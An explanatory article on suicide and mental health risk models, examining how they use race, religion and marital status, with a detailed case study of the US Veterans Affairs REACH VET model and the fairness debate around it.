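# Race, religion and marital status in suicide and mental health risk models: fairness and whether to include them

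## What is a clinical risk model, and how can it use race, religion or marital status?

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's recorded characteristics to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a heart attack, a return to hospital or a death by suicide. Hospitals and health systems use suicide risk models to identify patients who may need more care than they are getting. The characteristics a model uses, called predictors, are mostly clinical, such as earlier suicide attempts, diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays. Some models also include race, religion or marital status. These are called sensitive variables because using them to treat people differently raises legal or moral objections, and there is a long-running dispute over whether risk models should include them.

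### From health records to a score

Developers first choose an outcome and a time window, such as death by suicide within 90 days of a clinic visit. They then collect records of past patients whose outcomes they know, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that bring the model's predictions closest to those outcomes. The model then scores new patients, and the hospital flags everyone above a threshold, which may be a probability or a rank such as the top 5% of scores.

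*Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* (Boudreaux, Rundensteiner and colleagues, 2021) describes two models of this kind. The first used data from nearly 20 million visits by about 3 million patients in seven US health systems. Within 90 days of those visits, 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 suicides occurred. The developers started with 313 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood income, diagnoses and past injuries. They recorded diagnoses and emergency care separately for the previous 90 days, the previous year and the previous five years. The second model used the records of US veterans, 6,359 of whom had died by suicide, and its developers kept 61 of 381 candidate predictors. The Department of Veterans Affairs has run REACH VET, a programme that flags patients at risk, since 2017.

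The commonest fitting method is logistic regression, which accounts for 36% of the 167 models that Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed. A logistic model multiplies each predictor by its weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the sum to a probability:

sum = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

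In an example with invented numbers, the constant is −7, and the model adds 2 for an earlier suicide attempt, 1 for depression, 0.7 for male sex and 0.4 for being divorced. A married man with depression and an earlier attempt has a sum of −3.3, which converts to a risk of 3.6%. If he is divorced, the sum is −2.9 and the risk is 5.2%. With a threshold of 5%, the model flags him only if he is divorced. For a woman with none of the other risk factors, divorce raises the risk from 0.09% to 0.14%, still far below the threshold. Divorce multiplies the odds by about 1.5 in both cases, but it changes who is flagged only among patients already close to the threshold.

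A model with such a term for a sensitive variable is group-aware, and a model without one is group-blind. A group-aware model may not have a single number for the effect of race. For example, the model built on seven health systems included many interaction terms, in which a demographic variable changes the weight of a clinical one. Tree-based methods, which make up another 31% of the models in the review by Seyedsalehi and colleagues, split patients into smaller and smaller groups, so race could matter in one branch and not in another.

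A weight describes an association in the data used to build the model, which may not be causal. Sanz-Gómez, De La Vega-Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive validity of the SAD PERSONS and NO HOPE scales*, fitted a logistic model to suicides in Seville and a control group of people who had died suddenly of other causes. Physical illness had a weight of −2.04, as if being ill protected people from suicide, probably because some of the controls had died of chronic illnesses such as heart disease. Weights for marital status or race need the same caution.

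### Measuring accuracy

Ten patients, again invented, are enough to define the usual measures. The hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more.

| Patient | Marital status | Predicted risk | Flagged | Attempted suicide within 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | married | 60% | yes | yes |
| B | married | 40% | yes | no |
| C | unmarried | 30% | yes | no |
| D | married | 25% | no | no |
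| E | unmarried | 20% | no | yes |
| F | married | 5% | no | no |
| G | married | 5% | no | no |
| H | unmarried | 5% | no | no |
| I | unmarried | 5% | no | no |
| J | unmarried | 5% | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flagged beforehand. Here it flagged A but missed E, so sensitivity is 50%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flagged. Here it flagged two of those eight people, B and C, so the rate is 25%. Many papers instead give specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, which here is one in three.

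All of these change when the hospital moves the threshold, but the AUC does not. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 16 pairs of one person who made an attempt and one who did not. A outscores all eight people who made no attempt and E outscores five of them, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. Real models achieve similar results. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* (Somé, Noormohammadpour and Lange, 2024) found a mean AUC of about 0.80 for death by suicide in longitudinal studies.

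Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. The ten predicted risks add up to two expected attempts, and two people made an attempt, so the model is well calibrated overall. It is not well calibrated within the groups, because it predicted 1.35 attempts among the married patients and 0.65 among the unmarried, and each group had one. With ten patients this difference is noise, but the same proportions in a hundred thousand patients would mean that the model underestimates the risk of unmarried people.

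A model with a good AUC can still be poorly calibrated, since halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had assessed calibration for only 15 of the 167 suicide models. Some developers also artificially raise the share of suicides in the training data to make fitting easier, which inflates the predicted risks unless they correct for it afterwards. Developers had done this for 41 models and corrected the predicted risks for only one of them.

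### Predictor, audit label, threshold

Marital status did nothing in the table except sit in a column. A hospital could put it to work in three ways.

A risk model could use marital status as a predictor, as in the divorce example. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, counted the predictors in 102 models. Ethnicity appeared in nine, being divorced or unmarried in six, and being married in three, so the same characteristic can raise the score in one population and lower it in another. Religion is not on their list of recurring factors. Earlier self-harm or suicide attempts appeared in 68 models.

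The hospital could instead use marital status only for auditing. It would leave marital status out of the formula, wait for the outcomes, and then compute the measures for each group. In the table, sensitivity is 100% for married patients and zero for unmarried ones, which nobody could discover without a record of who is married. Similarly, a hospital that deletes race from its database as well as from its model cannot check whether the model works equally well for all racial groups.

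The hospital could also set a different threshold for each group. If it lowers the threshold to 20% for unmarried patients and keeps 30% for married ones, it correctly flags E and adds no false positives. But it then flags E, whose predicted risk is 20%, and not D, whose predicted risk is 25%, which D might reasonably question. Whether the change makes the system fairer depends on the fairness criterion used.

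A health system can accept one of these uses and reject the others. It can leave race out of the formula and apply one threshold to everybody, but still audit the model by race every year. It can also leave race out of the formula but set a different threshold for each racial group. The statement "our model does not use race" would then be true, even though race would still help decide who gets flagged.

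### Why nearly all flags are false positives

A fifth of the patients in the invented table attempted suicide, which is unrealistically high. The base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a group, is far lower for suicide in almost any real population.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of 53 studies. For suicide, the cohort studies gave a sensitivity of 45% and a false positive rate of 5%. Of 100,000 patients discharged from a psychiatric ward, about 0.5%, or 500 people, will die by suicide within a year. A model with that accuracy would flag 225 of them, along with 5% of the other 99,500 patients, which is 4,975 people. Its PPV would be 225 out of 5,200, or 4.3%. In the general population, where 0.01% of people die by suicide each year, the same model would flag about 5,000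 people in every 100,000 to find four or five of the ten who will die.

A flag multiplies the odds of the outcome by the sensitivity (here 45%) divided by the false positive rate (5%), which is nine. If the outcome is very rare, its odds are still low after a flag. The AUC doesn't take the base rate into account, so a model can have an AUC of 0.8 and be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

Published estimates are consistent with this arithmetic. Corke and colleagues put the PPV at 2.8% in cohort studies, so about 34 of every 35 people whom the models labelled high-risk did not die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues put it at 6%, or roughly 16 false positives in every 17 people labelled high-risk. Different thresholds probably explain part of the gap, since the models Corke and colleagues analysed had a false positive rate of 16%.

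A hospital can raise the PPV by flagging fewer people, but it then misses more suicides. In the veterans' data that Boudreaux and colleagues describe, people with the top 5% of scores accounted for 28.2% of the suicides, the top 1% for 11.8%, and the top 0.1% for 2.8%. Shortening the time window does not help either, because it lowers the base rate.

The term "false positive" is somewhat misleading here. If a well-calibrated model estimates a patient's risk at 4% and the patient survives, the estimate was not wrong, because 24 of every 25 such patients should survive. A low PPV therefore does not show that a model is faulty, and experts draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Spittal and colleagues consider the algorithms too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Seyedsalehi and colleagues respond to such pessimism that the best suicide models rank patients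 about as well as models in other branches of medicine. They also report that others defend the models because services with limited resources have to judge risk somehow and now rely on clinicians' subjective impressions. Much depends on what happens after a patient is flagged, since a needless detention does far more harm than a needless phone call.

### What happens to a flagged patient

One of the milder responses to a sign of suicide risk is a call. In two trials that *Suicide risk and REDCap* (2026) describes, questionnaire answers above a set threshold triggered an automatic alert, and a licensed clinician then contacted the participant. *Clinical predictors of suicide reattempts in the VigilanS follow-up program* (Marie, Berrouiguet and colleagues, 2026) describes a French programme that telephones people for six months after they leave hospital following a suicide attempt, and for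 another six months if their risk is high. Neither example depends on a model that scores health records, but a flag from such a model can lead to the same kind of contact.

More often, a flag or a positive screening answer leads to a fuller assessment. In the usual workflow of three US health systems, a clinician who confirms the risk refers the patient to outpatient services, the emergency department or an inpatient ward, according to *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (2025). The classic responses to a high-risk label are close observation by nurses and admission to a psychiatric ward.

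The most coercive response to a high risk score is compulsory care. The algorithm in *Digitalized suicide risk assessment in emergency psychiatry services* (2026) scores patients from 0 to 100 and recommends admission above 75, with involuntary admission "considered where appropriate", though the clinician makes the final decision. A high-risk label can also restrict other care. *Suicide risk assessment* (2026) lists postponed trauma treatment and loss of access to parts of the mental health system among its effects, and warns that patients labelled low-risk may get little or no follow-up. A flag can therefore help or harm a patient, which matters when judging whether it is ethical to let race or religion influence it.

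### The SAD PERSONS checklist

Clinicians were scoring patients on demographic traits decades before anyone applied machine learning to health records. SAD PERSONS, a checklist from 1983, is named for the initials of its ten risk factors: male sex, age (under 19 or over 45), depression, previous attempts, ethanol (alcohol) abuse, loss of rational thinking, lack of social support, an organised plan, no spouse, and sickness. Each is worth one point. The checklist is in effect a risk model with equal weights that nobody fitted to data.

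NHS Scotland's *SAD PERSONS SCALE*, a handout for emergency staff, suggests sending patients with 0 to 2 points home with follow-up and admitting those with 7 or more. It leaves the choice open for 3 to 6 points and is meant only as a guide. If a patient has 6 points from other items, the point for having no partner brings the total to 7, and the handout then suggests admission.

Bolton (2012) notes in *Predicting Suicide Attempts With the SAD PERSONS Scale* that the 1983 study proposed the scale without testing whether it predicted anything. When Bolton tested it on 4,019 presentations to emergency psychiatry in two Canadian hospitals, the AUC for a suicide attempt in the next six months was 0.572, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Only 5.3% of high scorers returned with an attempt, and patients between 19 and 45 were more likely to return than others, the opposite of what the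 age item assumes. Saunders, Brand and colleagues (2014), in *The sad truth about the SADPERSONS Scale*, followed 126 emergency admissions after self-harm and found a sensitivity of 6.6% for further self-harm. In the Seville data, half of the people who had died by suicide scored as low risk.

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also object to the scale on fairness grounds. It gives women between 19 and 45 no points for sex or age, so these women tend to score lower. The researchers worry that this encourages staff to dismiss self-harm by young women as attention-seeking.

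England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has since told clinicians not to use such tools to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment or goes home. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* summarises this 2022 guideline. Seyedsalehi and colleagues object that the evidence review behind the advice covered only two studies.

SAD PERSONS is still in use. Nagamura, Terayama and colleagues (2026), in *High SAD PERSONS scale scores are associated with subsequent psychiatric admission*, recommend it to emergency doctors in Japan as an early warning that a patient may need a psychiatric bed. At their hospital, 60.3% of patients with five or more points were later admitted involuntarily, compared with 18.4% of the rest. They calculated the scores afterwards from the records, so the checklist cannot have caused those admissions.

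## How did the US veterans' suicide model use race, and why was it removed?

Like the SAD PERSONS checklist, the first version of REACH VET gave patients points for being male and factored in whether they had a spouse. It also gave points for being White. Unlike the checklist, it used weights that its developers had fitted to patient records. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used this version from 2017 until June 2025, when it switched to a model that does not use race or ethnicity as a predictor.

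### From 381 variables to 61

VA researchers began working on suicide prediction in 2013, when the department relied mainly on clinicians' judgment. One of them, McCarthy, reports in the presentation *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on a standard question about suicidal thoughts.

For each month from 2009 to 2011, the researchers took every patient of the VA health system who had died by suicide and a random 1% of those who had survived. They fitted a logistic regression with 381 variables to one part of the data and tested it on the other. The model was a proof of concept, and its main result was that risk was highly concentrated. Patients with the top 0.1% of scores died by suicide at a rate of 1,079 per 100,000 per year, 30 times the rate for all patients (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025, *Evaluating the accuracy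 of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*).

A model with 381 variables is slow to run every month, and it can fit accidents of the training data that do not recur in new patients. The VA brought in Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor of health care policy, to shorten it. As Kessler explains in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), accuracy rises as variables are added, then flattens, and eventually falls. To find the best number, the developers added predictors one at a time and checked each model on data held back from the fitting. To choose the predictors themselves, they used a penalised regression called an elastic net, which minimises

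prediction error + λ × (α × sum of |b| + (1 − α) × sum of b²)

where the b's are the weights, λ sets how heavily large weights count against the model, and α sets the balance between the two penalties. The first penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful variables to exactly zero, which removes them. The second encourages variables that carry overlapping information to share the weight among themselves. The result was a model with 61 predictors that concentrated risk about as well as the original.

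The VA ran the 61-predictor model every month on everyone who had used its health services in the past two years, about 6 million people. It then flagged the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each of about 140 facilities, or roughly 46 patients per facility. Because the VA ranked patients within each facility, a score high enough for a flag at one facility could be too low at another. Flagging a set percentage also fixed the number of flags, so a predictor that lifted one patient into the top 0.1% pushed another out.

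### The weight on race

In May 2017, the Veterans Health Administration (2017), the VA's health care arm, listed all the coefficients in a slide presentation. Here are some of them, with how much each multiplies the odds of suicide.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.584 | 1.79 |
| Non-White | −0.118 | 0.89 |
| Male | 0.456 | 1.58 |
| Married or cohabiting | −0.202 | 0.82 |
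| Suicide attempt in the past month | 0.093 | 1.10 |
| Suicide attempt in the past 6 months | 0.462 | 1.59 |
| Suicide attempt in the past 18 months | 0.557 | 1.75 |
| Psychiatric discharge in the past month | 0.608 | 1.84 |
| Depression diagnosis in the past 24 months | 0.377 | 1.46 |

The slides don't define abbreviated names such as "rwhite" and "rnwhite", so the labels in this table are inferred from the names. The model has separate terms for White and non-White patients, which suggests a third group for whom both terms are zero, probably patients whose race the VA had not recorded. The model has no term for religion.

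If two patients have identical records except that one is White and the other is not, their sums differ by 0.584 + 0.118 = 0.702. Since e^0.702 is about 2.02, the White patient's predicted odds of suicide are about twice as high. This difference is larger than the 18-month attempt term, so a White patient with no recorded attempt scores higher than an otherwise identical non-White patient who attempted suicide a year ago (0.584 against 0.439 from these terms).

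If the attempt was two weeks ago, it falls inside all three windows, so it adds 0.093 + 0.462 + 0.557 = 1.112 and triples the odds. The non-White patient would then score higher than the White one. But the model also scores men higher than women. A White man with no attempt gets 1.040 from his race and sex, while a non-White woman who attempted suicide two weeks ago gets 0.994 from her race and the attempt. If the rest of their records were the same, he would rank slightly above her.

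In practice, the two patients' records would rarely match in every other respect. Someone who has just attempted suicide has often also been to an emergency department or a psychiatric ward, and the model has separate terms for both. A psychiatric discharge in the past month adds about 1.4, including the terms for longer time windows, which is twice the racial difference. The example therefore shows how much race could matter between two similar patients, but it doesn't show that the model generally ranked White patients without a history above non-White patients in crisis.

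Marital status mattered less. A married or cohabiting patient's odds were 18% lower than those of an otherwise identical patient without a partner. The model also had three interaction terms, which the slides identify only by number. Two of them are probably the extra points that journalists later reported for divorced men and widowed men. If so, a divorced or widowed man's odds were between a quarter and a third higher than a married man's, while divorce or widowhood raised a woman's odds no more than never having married did.

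As in the Seville model, the weights are not causal effects. Homelessness has a coefficient of −0.120, which lowers a patient's predicted risk. Yet the patients the model flagged used homelessness services more than the average VA patient. Other predictors, such as substance use and psychiatric stays, probably account for much of the risk that homeless veterans face. Similarly, the race terms reflect how often White and non-White patients with otherwise similar records had died by suicide in the VA's data, whatever the reason.

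The sums are also not calibrated probabilities. With an intercept of −6.63, a patient for whom every other term is zero would have a monthly risk of 0.13%, more than 40 times the average that Harris and colleagues measured in 2018. This is probably because the developers sampled only 1% of the survivors, which inflates the predicted risks. The inflation doesn't change the ranking of patients, which is all the VA used.

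Ranking patients within each facility also limited the effect of race. At a hospital where every patient is White, the race term adds 0.584 to every score and leaves the order unchanged. The term could change the list only at facilities with both White and non-White patients, where it moved some White patients above non-White ones. It is unknown how many places on the list depended on it.

### What a flag did for veterans

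At each facility, a REACH VET coordinator finds the right clinician for every flagged patient. The clinician reviews the patient's care, considers changes such as a safety plan (a written list of steps to take in a crisis), and contacts the patient. A VA official quoted by Government Executive said that clinicians tell veterans they have been identified as being at elevated risk and offer them resources. This is mild compared with other responses to a high risk score, so critics of REACH VET have mostly worried about veterans who miss out on this help rather than those who are flagged.

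The list reaches people whom other methods miss. According to the Veterans Health Administration's slides, clinicians had identified only 30% of the top 0.1% as high-risk from signs and symptoms. *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, also found that the programme identified veterans whom other screening had not flagged.

The main evaluation, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), applied the algorithm to old records to find the 36,604 veterans it would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and compared them with the 40,816 it flagged in 2017 and 2018. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because patients enter the top 0.1% at their worst moments and many would improve anyway. The study also tracked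 patients in both periods who had just missed the threshold, scoring between the top 0.3% and the top 0.1%, to remove changes that affected everybody.

In the programme years, the share of flagged veterans with a recorded suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points from the six months before the flag to the six months after it, compared with 4 points among those who had just missed the threshold. Before the programme, the corresponding falls were 7 and 3 points. The extra fall was therefore 6 points with the programme and 4 points without it, which leaves an estimated effect of 2 points. Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points, a surprisingly large change for such an adjustment. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, particularly since closer attention to flagged patients should lead staff to record more attempts.

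Flagged veterans also completed slightly more outpatient appointments (0.31 over six months), missed a smaller share of their appointments, and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Among those without a recent safety plan, 16.8% received one within six months, compared with 12.8% of similar veterans before the programme.

McCarthy and colleagues detected no effect on deaths. Of the flagged veterans whose cause of death they could check, 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) before the programme. The adjusted estimate was an increase of 0.07 percentage points (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.19). At the earlier death rate, this means the programme could have prevented about a quarter of suicides in this group or none. The researchers calculated that they would have needed at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% reduction,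 about three times as many as they had. A follow-up analysis reported in McCarthy's presentation also found no reduction in deaths.

Researchers disagree about why. *SAFEGUARD*, a 2026 paper on suicide prevention in the military, suggests that the programme is too broad and its interventions too varied. Harris and colleagues point to the model's accuracy. They applied it to five months of data from 2018. Each month, it put about 6,276 patients in the top 0.1%. On average, 3.4 of them died by suicide within 30 days, so the PPV was 0.054%, or about one in 1,850. Patients below the threshold accounted for 98.1% of suicides.

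Some of that is unavoidable, because there were only about 179 suicides a month among more than 6 million patients. Even a perfect model would have had a PPV of only 2.8% on a list of that length. The list's PPV was higher, at 5.2%, for suicide attempts and deaths combined. But if a group accounts for only about 2% of the suicides in a month, preventing every death in it would hardly change the VA's overall suicide rate. Kessler told Government Executive that applying a different model only to recently hospitalised veterans would find three times as many of those who later die by suicide, for the same money and effort.

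The evaluation gives results for all flagged veterans together, so it can't show whether White and non-White veterans benefited equally from a flag, or what patients lost when the race term kept them off the list.

### The 2024 criticism

The public dispute began over the model's treatment of women. In March 2024, the charity Disabled American Veterans published a report criticising the model for ignoring military sexual trauma, meaning sexual assault or harassment during service. In May, The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation by the journalist Aaron Glantz, reported that the model favoured White men and gave preference to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. It also reported that the model left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, which are linked to higher suicide risk among female veterans.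 The suicide rate among female veterans had risen by 24% between 2020 and 2021, about four times the increase among men.

Matthew Miller, the VA's director of suicide prevention, replied that the developers had considered sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables. They left it out because other variables predicted suicide better, including being a man, especially a White man. Divorce and the death of a spouse predicted suicide among men but not women.

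This reasonably describes how the selection method works, but it doesn't answer the complaint. A penalised regression keeps the variables that improve predictions across the whole population, and women were a small part of it. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell the VA that they have experienced military sexual trauma. If 9% of patients are women, which is roughly their share of the people the VA serves, only about 5% of all patients report it. A variable like that can matter a great deal to women's risk and still barely improve the model's overall fit. Joy Ilem of Disabled American Veterans told The Fuller Project that the VA's own researchers had found that men and women have different risk factors.

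Underreporting can further weaken the measured link between sexual trauma and suicide. Many veterans do not tell their doctors about sexual trauma, so they appear in the records as never having experienced it. If these veterans also have a raised risk, the difference in risk between the two recorded groups shrinks. Naomi Mathis, also of Disabled American Veterans, objected in Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) that the VA was using a lack of statistical significance to overlook even those who do report it.

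The VA told Nextgov/FCW that the model prioritised the patients at highest risk, not men, although it acknowledged that "being male does have a positive value". The suicide rate is higher among male veterans than among female veterans, so any accurate ranking by absolute risk will tend to put men near the top. Women made up 7% of the veterans flagged in 2017 and 2018, but that alone doesn't show that the model was unfair to them. It would be a more serious fault if the model failed to identify which women were at risk, and leaving out their main risk factors makes that more likely.

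Race received less attention, despite the headline about White men. Meredith Broussard, a researcher at New York University, told The Fuller Project that when an algorithm favours a majority group and someone defends it as "just math", the math usually reflects systemic bias. Nobody outside the VA could properly check the model for such bias, because the department declined to release data on the veterans it had flagged. A spokesperson said the VA had tested whether the model estimated risk fairly across demographic groups, but gave no results.

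The outside study *Characterizing veteran suicide decedents that were not classified as high suicide risk* (2024) examined VA patients who had died by suicide. Those whom the model had not ranked as high-risk were more often Black, Native American or Pacific Islander, and more often older and married. The model's race and marriage terms would tend to produce the racial and marital differences. But the model also depends heavily on psychiatric records, so the same pattern could appear without any demographic terms if these patients had received less mental health care.

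In September 2024, Jon Tester, who chaired the Senate committee on veterans' affairs, introduced a bill that would have required the VA to add the two trauma variables within 60 days of the bill becoming law (The Markup, 2024). The VA was already revising the model when he introduced the bill.

### Version 2.0

The VA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence but leaves out race and ethnicity. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*, a Military.com article from December 2025, presents the removal as a response to concerns about racial bias. Evan Carey, the VA official it quotes, said more generally that the update was meant to keep the model good at identifying the veterans at highest risk.

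It is harder to trace the removal of race to a specific demand than the addition of the trauma variables. Disabled American Veterans and Tester, through his bill, had asked the VA to add predictors for women, but in the press accounts neither asked it to remove race. Federal policy may have contributed. President Biden had ordered agencies in 2023 to ensure that their AI systems did not discriminate, and the VA had submitted REACH VET for review under one of those orders. In such a review, it would have been awkward to defend a model that explicitly gave White patients a higher score, however accurate it was.

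Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide*, a summary of a 2026 paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, says the developers built the new version, 2.0, using 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. They combined the predictions of several models instead of using a single regression. According to the summary, version 2.0 identifies more cases, concentrates risk more strongly and performs equitably across demographic groups. The summary gives no figures for any group and doesn't define "equitable", which could mean equal sensitivity, equal calibration or something else.

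The 650 predictors include demographic ones, but the summary does not name them, so marital status may still be among them. The predictors also include characteristics of the area where a veteran lives. Because US neighbourhoods differ in racial composition, these variables could bring back some of the information that the VA removed when it dropped race.

The better results show that a model without race can outperform an older one that used it, but not that race was unnecessary. The developers also replaced the training data, used ten times as many predictors, changed the fitting method and added the trauma variables. Any of these changes could have improved accuracy by more than removing race reduced it. Including race in version 2.0 might have made it more accurate or made no difference.

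The effect of removing race on who gets flagged is just as hard to isolate. If the VA had deleted the two race terms from the old model and changed nothing else, the difference of 0.702 between otherwise identical patients would have disappeared. Because the number of flags is fixed, some non-White veterans would have replaced White veterans on the list. In the new model, other predictors may reproduce part of that difference, and the trauma variables also move some women up. To measure the effect, the VA would have to fit version 2.0 to the same records with and without race, then compare the two lists and the deaths each one missed.

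## How much do these variables add to the prediction of suicide?

Race and marital status are clearly associated with suicide, and religion less consistently so. But a variable associated with suicide adds value to a model only if it improves predictions that already use everything else in the patient's record. The few direct tests suggest that these variables add little to a model with a detailed clinical history, although no test has isolated one of them in a suicide model.

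### Large odds ratios, small AUCs

Yin, Workman and colleagues (2024), in *Sexual and Gender Minority Status and Suicide Mortality*, compared 21,942 US veterans who had died by suicide with the same number who had not. The odds ratios and AUCs in this table are calculated from their counts, without adjusting for other variables.

| Characteristic | Died by suicide | Controls | Odds ratio | AUC of this characteristic alone |
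| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not recorded as non-Hispanic Black | 95.4% | 83.8% | 4.0 | 0.56 |
| Not recorded as married | 58.1% | 44.7% | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| No religion, or religion unknown | 30.1% | 21.9% | 1.5 | 0.54 |

For a yes-or-no characteristic, the AUC is

AUC = ½ + (p − q) / 2

where p is the share of people with the characteristic among those who died and q is the share among the controls. An odds ratio of 4 sounds large, but 84% of the controls are also in the higher-risk group, so race alone ranks people only slightly better than chance. Marital status has a much smaller odds ratio and a slightly higher AUC, because it splits the veterans more evenly. The neural network that Yin and colleagues trained on 203 predictors, including all three of these, had an AUC of 0.77.

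Missing data complicate these comparisons. Race was unknown for 7% of the veterans who died and 2% of the controls, so the odds of suicide were nearly four times as high for veterans of unknown race as for White veterans. Veterans whose race was not recorded probably had little contact with the VA. The study design may also have contributed, because every control had to have a clinic visit in the year the matched veteran died. Missing data also affect the religion figures, because the study combines veterans who have no religion with those whose religion is unknown.

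### Deaths and attempts follow different racial patterns

In the same data, White veterans had 3.9 times the odds of suicide of Black veterans, and Hispanic veterans had about half the odds of White veterans. But in two studies of suicide attempts, recorded attempts were at least as common among Black patients as among White patients. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) reports that at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a suicide attempt followed within 30 days of 0.20% of visits by Black patients and 0.17% of visits by White patients. That difference could easily be chance, but staff also recorded suicidal thoughts more often after visits by Black patients (1.81% against 1.17%). Among the adolescents in *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 0.55% of Black patients and 0.37%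 of White patients had a recorded attempt.

Differences between other groups can be larger. Healio (2023) reports that 6.5 of every 1,000 outpatient mental health visits at Kaiser Permanente Northern California were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. The rate was 19.3 per 1,000 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 4.6 per 1,000 for patients whose race was unreported or in none of the main categories.

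A race term fitted to deaths would therefore tend to lower Black patients' scores, while one fitted to attempts might raise them. Developers often train models on attempts, which are much more common than deaths. The Vanderbilt model, for example, was trained on attempts and uses race as a predictor. If a hospital used such a model to prevent deaths, the race term could push scores in the wrong direction. Part of the gap in deaths may also be a recording error, if officials more often classify suicides in some groups as accidents.

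### Veterans leaving psychiatric hospital

*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) tested all three variables alongside a very detailed medical history. The study covered 391,018 psychiatric admissions to VA hospitals from 2010 to 2013. Within a year of discharge, 771 veterans died by suicide. Because some had been admitted more than once, 1,195 admissions counted as followed by suicide. The researchers built their models on the earlier admissions and tested them on the later ones.

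They began with fairly small logistic regressions, one for each of five periods, from the first week after discharge to the whole year. The predictors were mainly demographic and geographic, plus homelessness and whether the VA had already marked the patient as high-risk. No diagnoses were included. White patients had 4.2 times the odds of Black patients in the first week and 2.4 to 3.0 times over longer periods. Baptists had much lower odds than other Protestants, with odds ratios of 0.00 to 0.17 in the first week and 0.26 to 0.5 later.

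An odds ratio of 0.00 for a Baptist category almost certainly means that nobody in that category died by suicide. The suicide rates in the study imply that fewer than 90 of the admissions ended in suicide within a week. The regression estimated 35 coefficients from these deaths, so the first-week figures for small religious groups are close to useless.

For the main model, the researchers started with more than 89,000 candidate predictors, of which 8,071 passed a first screening for the 12-month version. They combined several fitting methods, including random forests, neural networks and penalised regressions, and weighted each by how well it predicted held-back data. The shortage of early deaths affected these models too. In predicting first-week suicides, the model fitted to that week had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the model fitted to the whole year.

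Over the full year, the 12-month model had an AUC of 0.74. The 5% of admissions with the highest scores accounted for 22.4% of the suicides, with a PPV of 1.2%. Kessler and colleagues also estimated how much each type of predictor contributed to the scores.

| Type of predictor | Share of importance |
| --- | --- |
| Mental disorders and their treatment | 51.1% |
| Earlier suicidal behaviour | 14.8% |
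| Socio-demographic characteristics | 11.8% |
| Characteristics of the area where the patient lived | 11.5% |
| Physical disorders | 6.6% |
| Accidents, assaults and social problems in the diagnostic codes | 2.9% |
| Medications with suicide warnings, and medical procedures | 0.9% |

The 11.8% for socio-demographic characteristics includes age and sex, and excludes several variables that depend on race but count as characteristics of the area, so it is not a measure of race. The ten most important predictors included "non-Hispanic Black" and an interaction between being White and the percentage of White residents in the neighbourhood. A similar interaction for Black patients was in the top 25, and the top 50 also included "non-Hispanic White" and the percentages of Black and Hispanic residents. Neither religion nor marital status appeared in the top 50.

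These rankings show how much the model relied on a variable, but not how much accuracy it would lose without that variable. The researchers computed them by fitting a second model to the first model's scores and measuring how much worse it did when they replaced a variable with random noise. They did not rebuild the suicide model without race. A rebuilt model could recover some of the lost information from other predictors, such as the racial composition of the neighbourhood.

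A variable can also look unimportant because other variables contain the same information. Bipolar disorder strongly predicted suicide on its own but added surprisingly little to the full model, because patients with bipolar disorder also had more earlier suicidal behaviour and more social risk factors. Marital status may have dropped out of the top 50 for a similar reason.

### Married compared with whom?

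The sign of a marital status coefficient can differ between studies. In the first version of REACH VET, being married or cohabiting lowered a patient's score. In the small regressions by Kessler and colleagues, married patients had 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of separated patients over six and twelve months, which seems to mean marriage raises the risk.

Some of this comes from the choice of reference group. A regression estimates the odds for each category relative to a baseline category, and the researchers chose separated patients as the baseline. Never-married patients had 2.5 to 2.9 times the odds of separated patients, and in the same regression married patients had roughly 40% lower odds than never-married patients. With never-married patients as the baseline, marriage would have looked protective, but every patient's predicted risk would have been the same.

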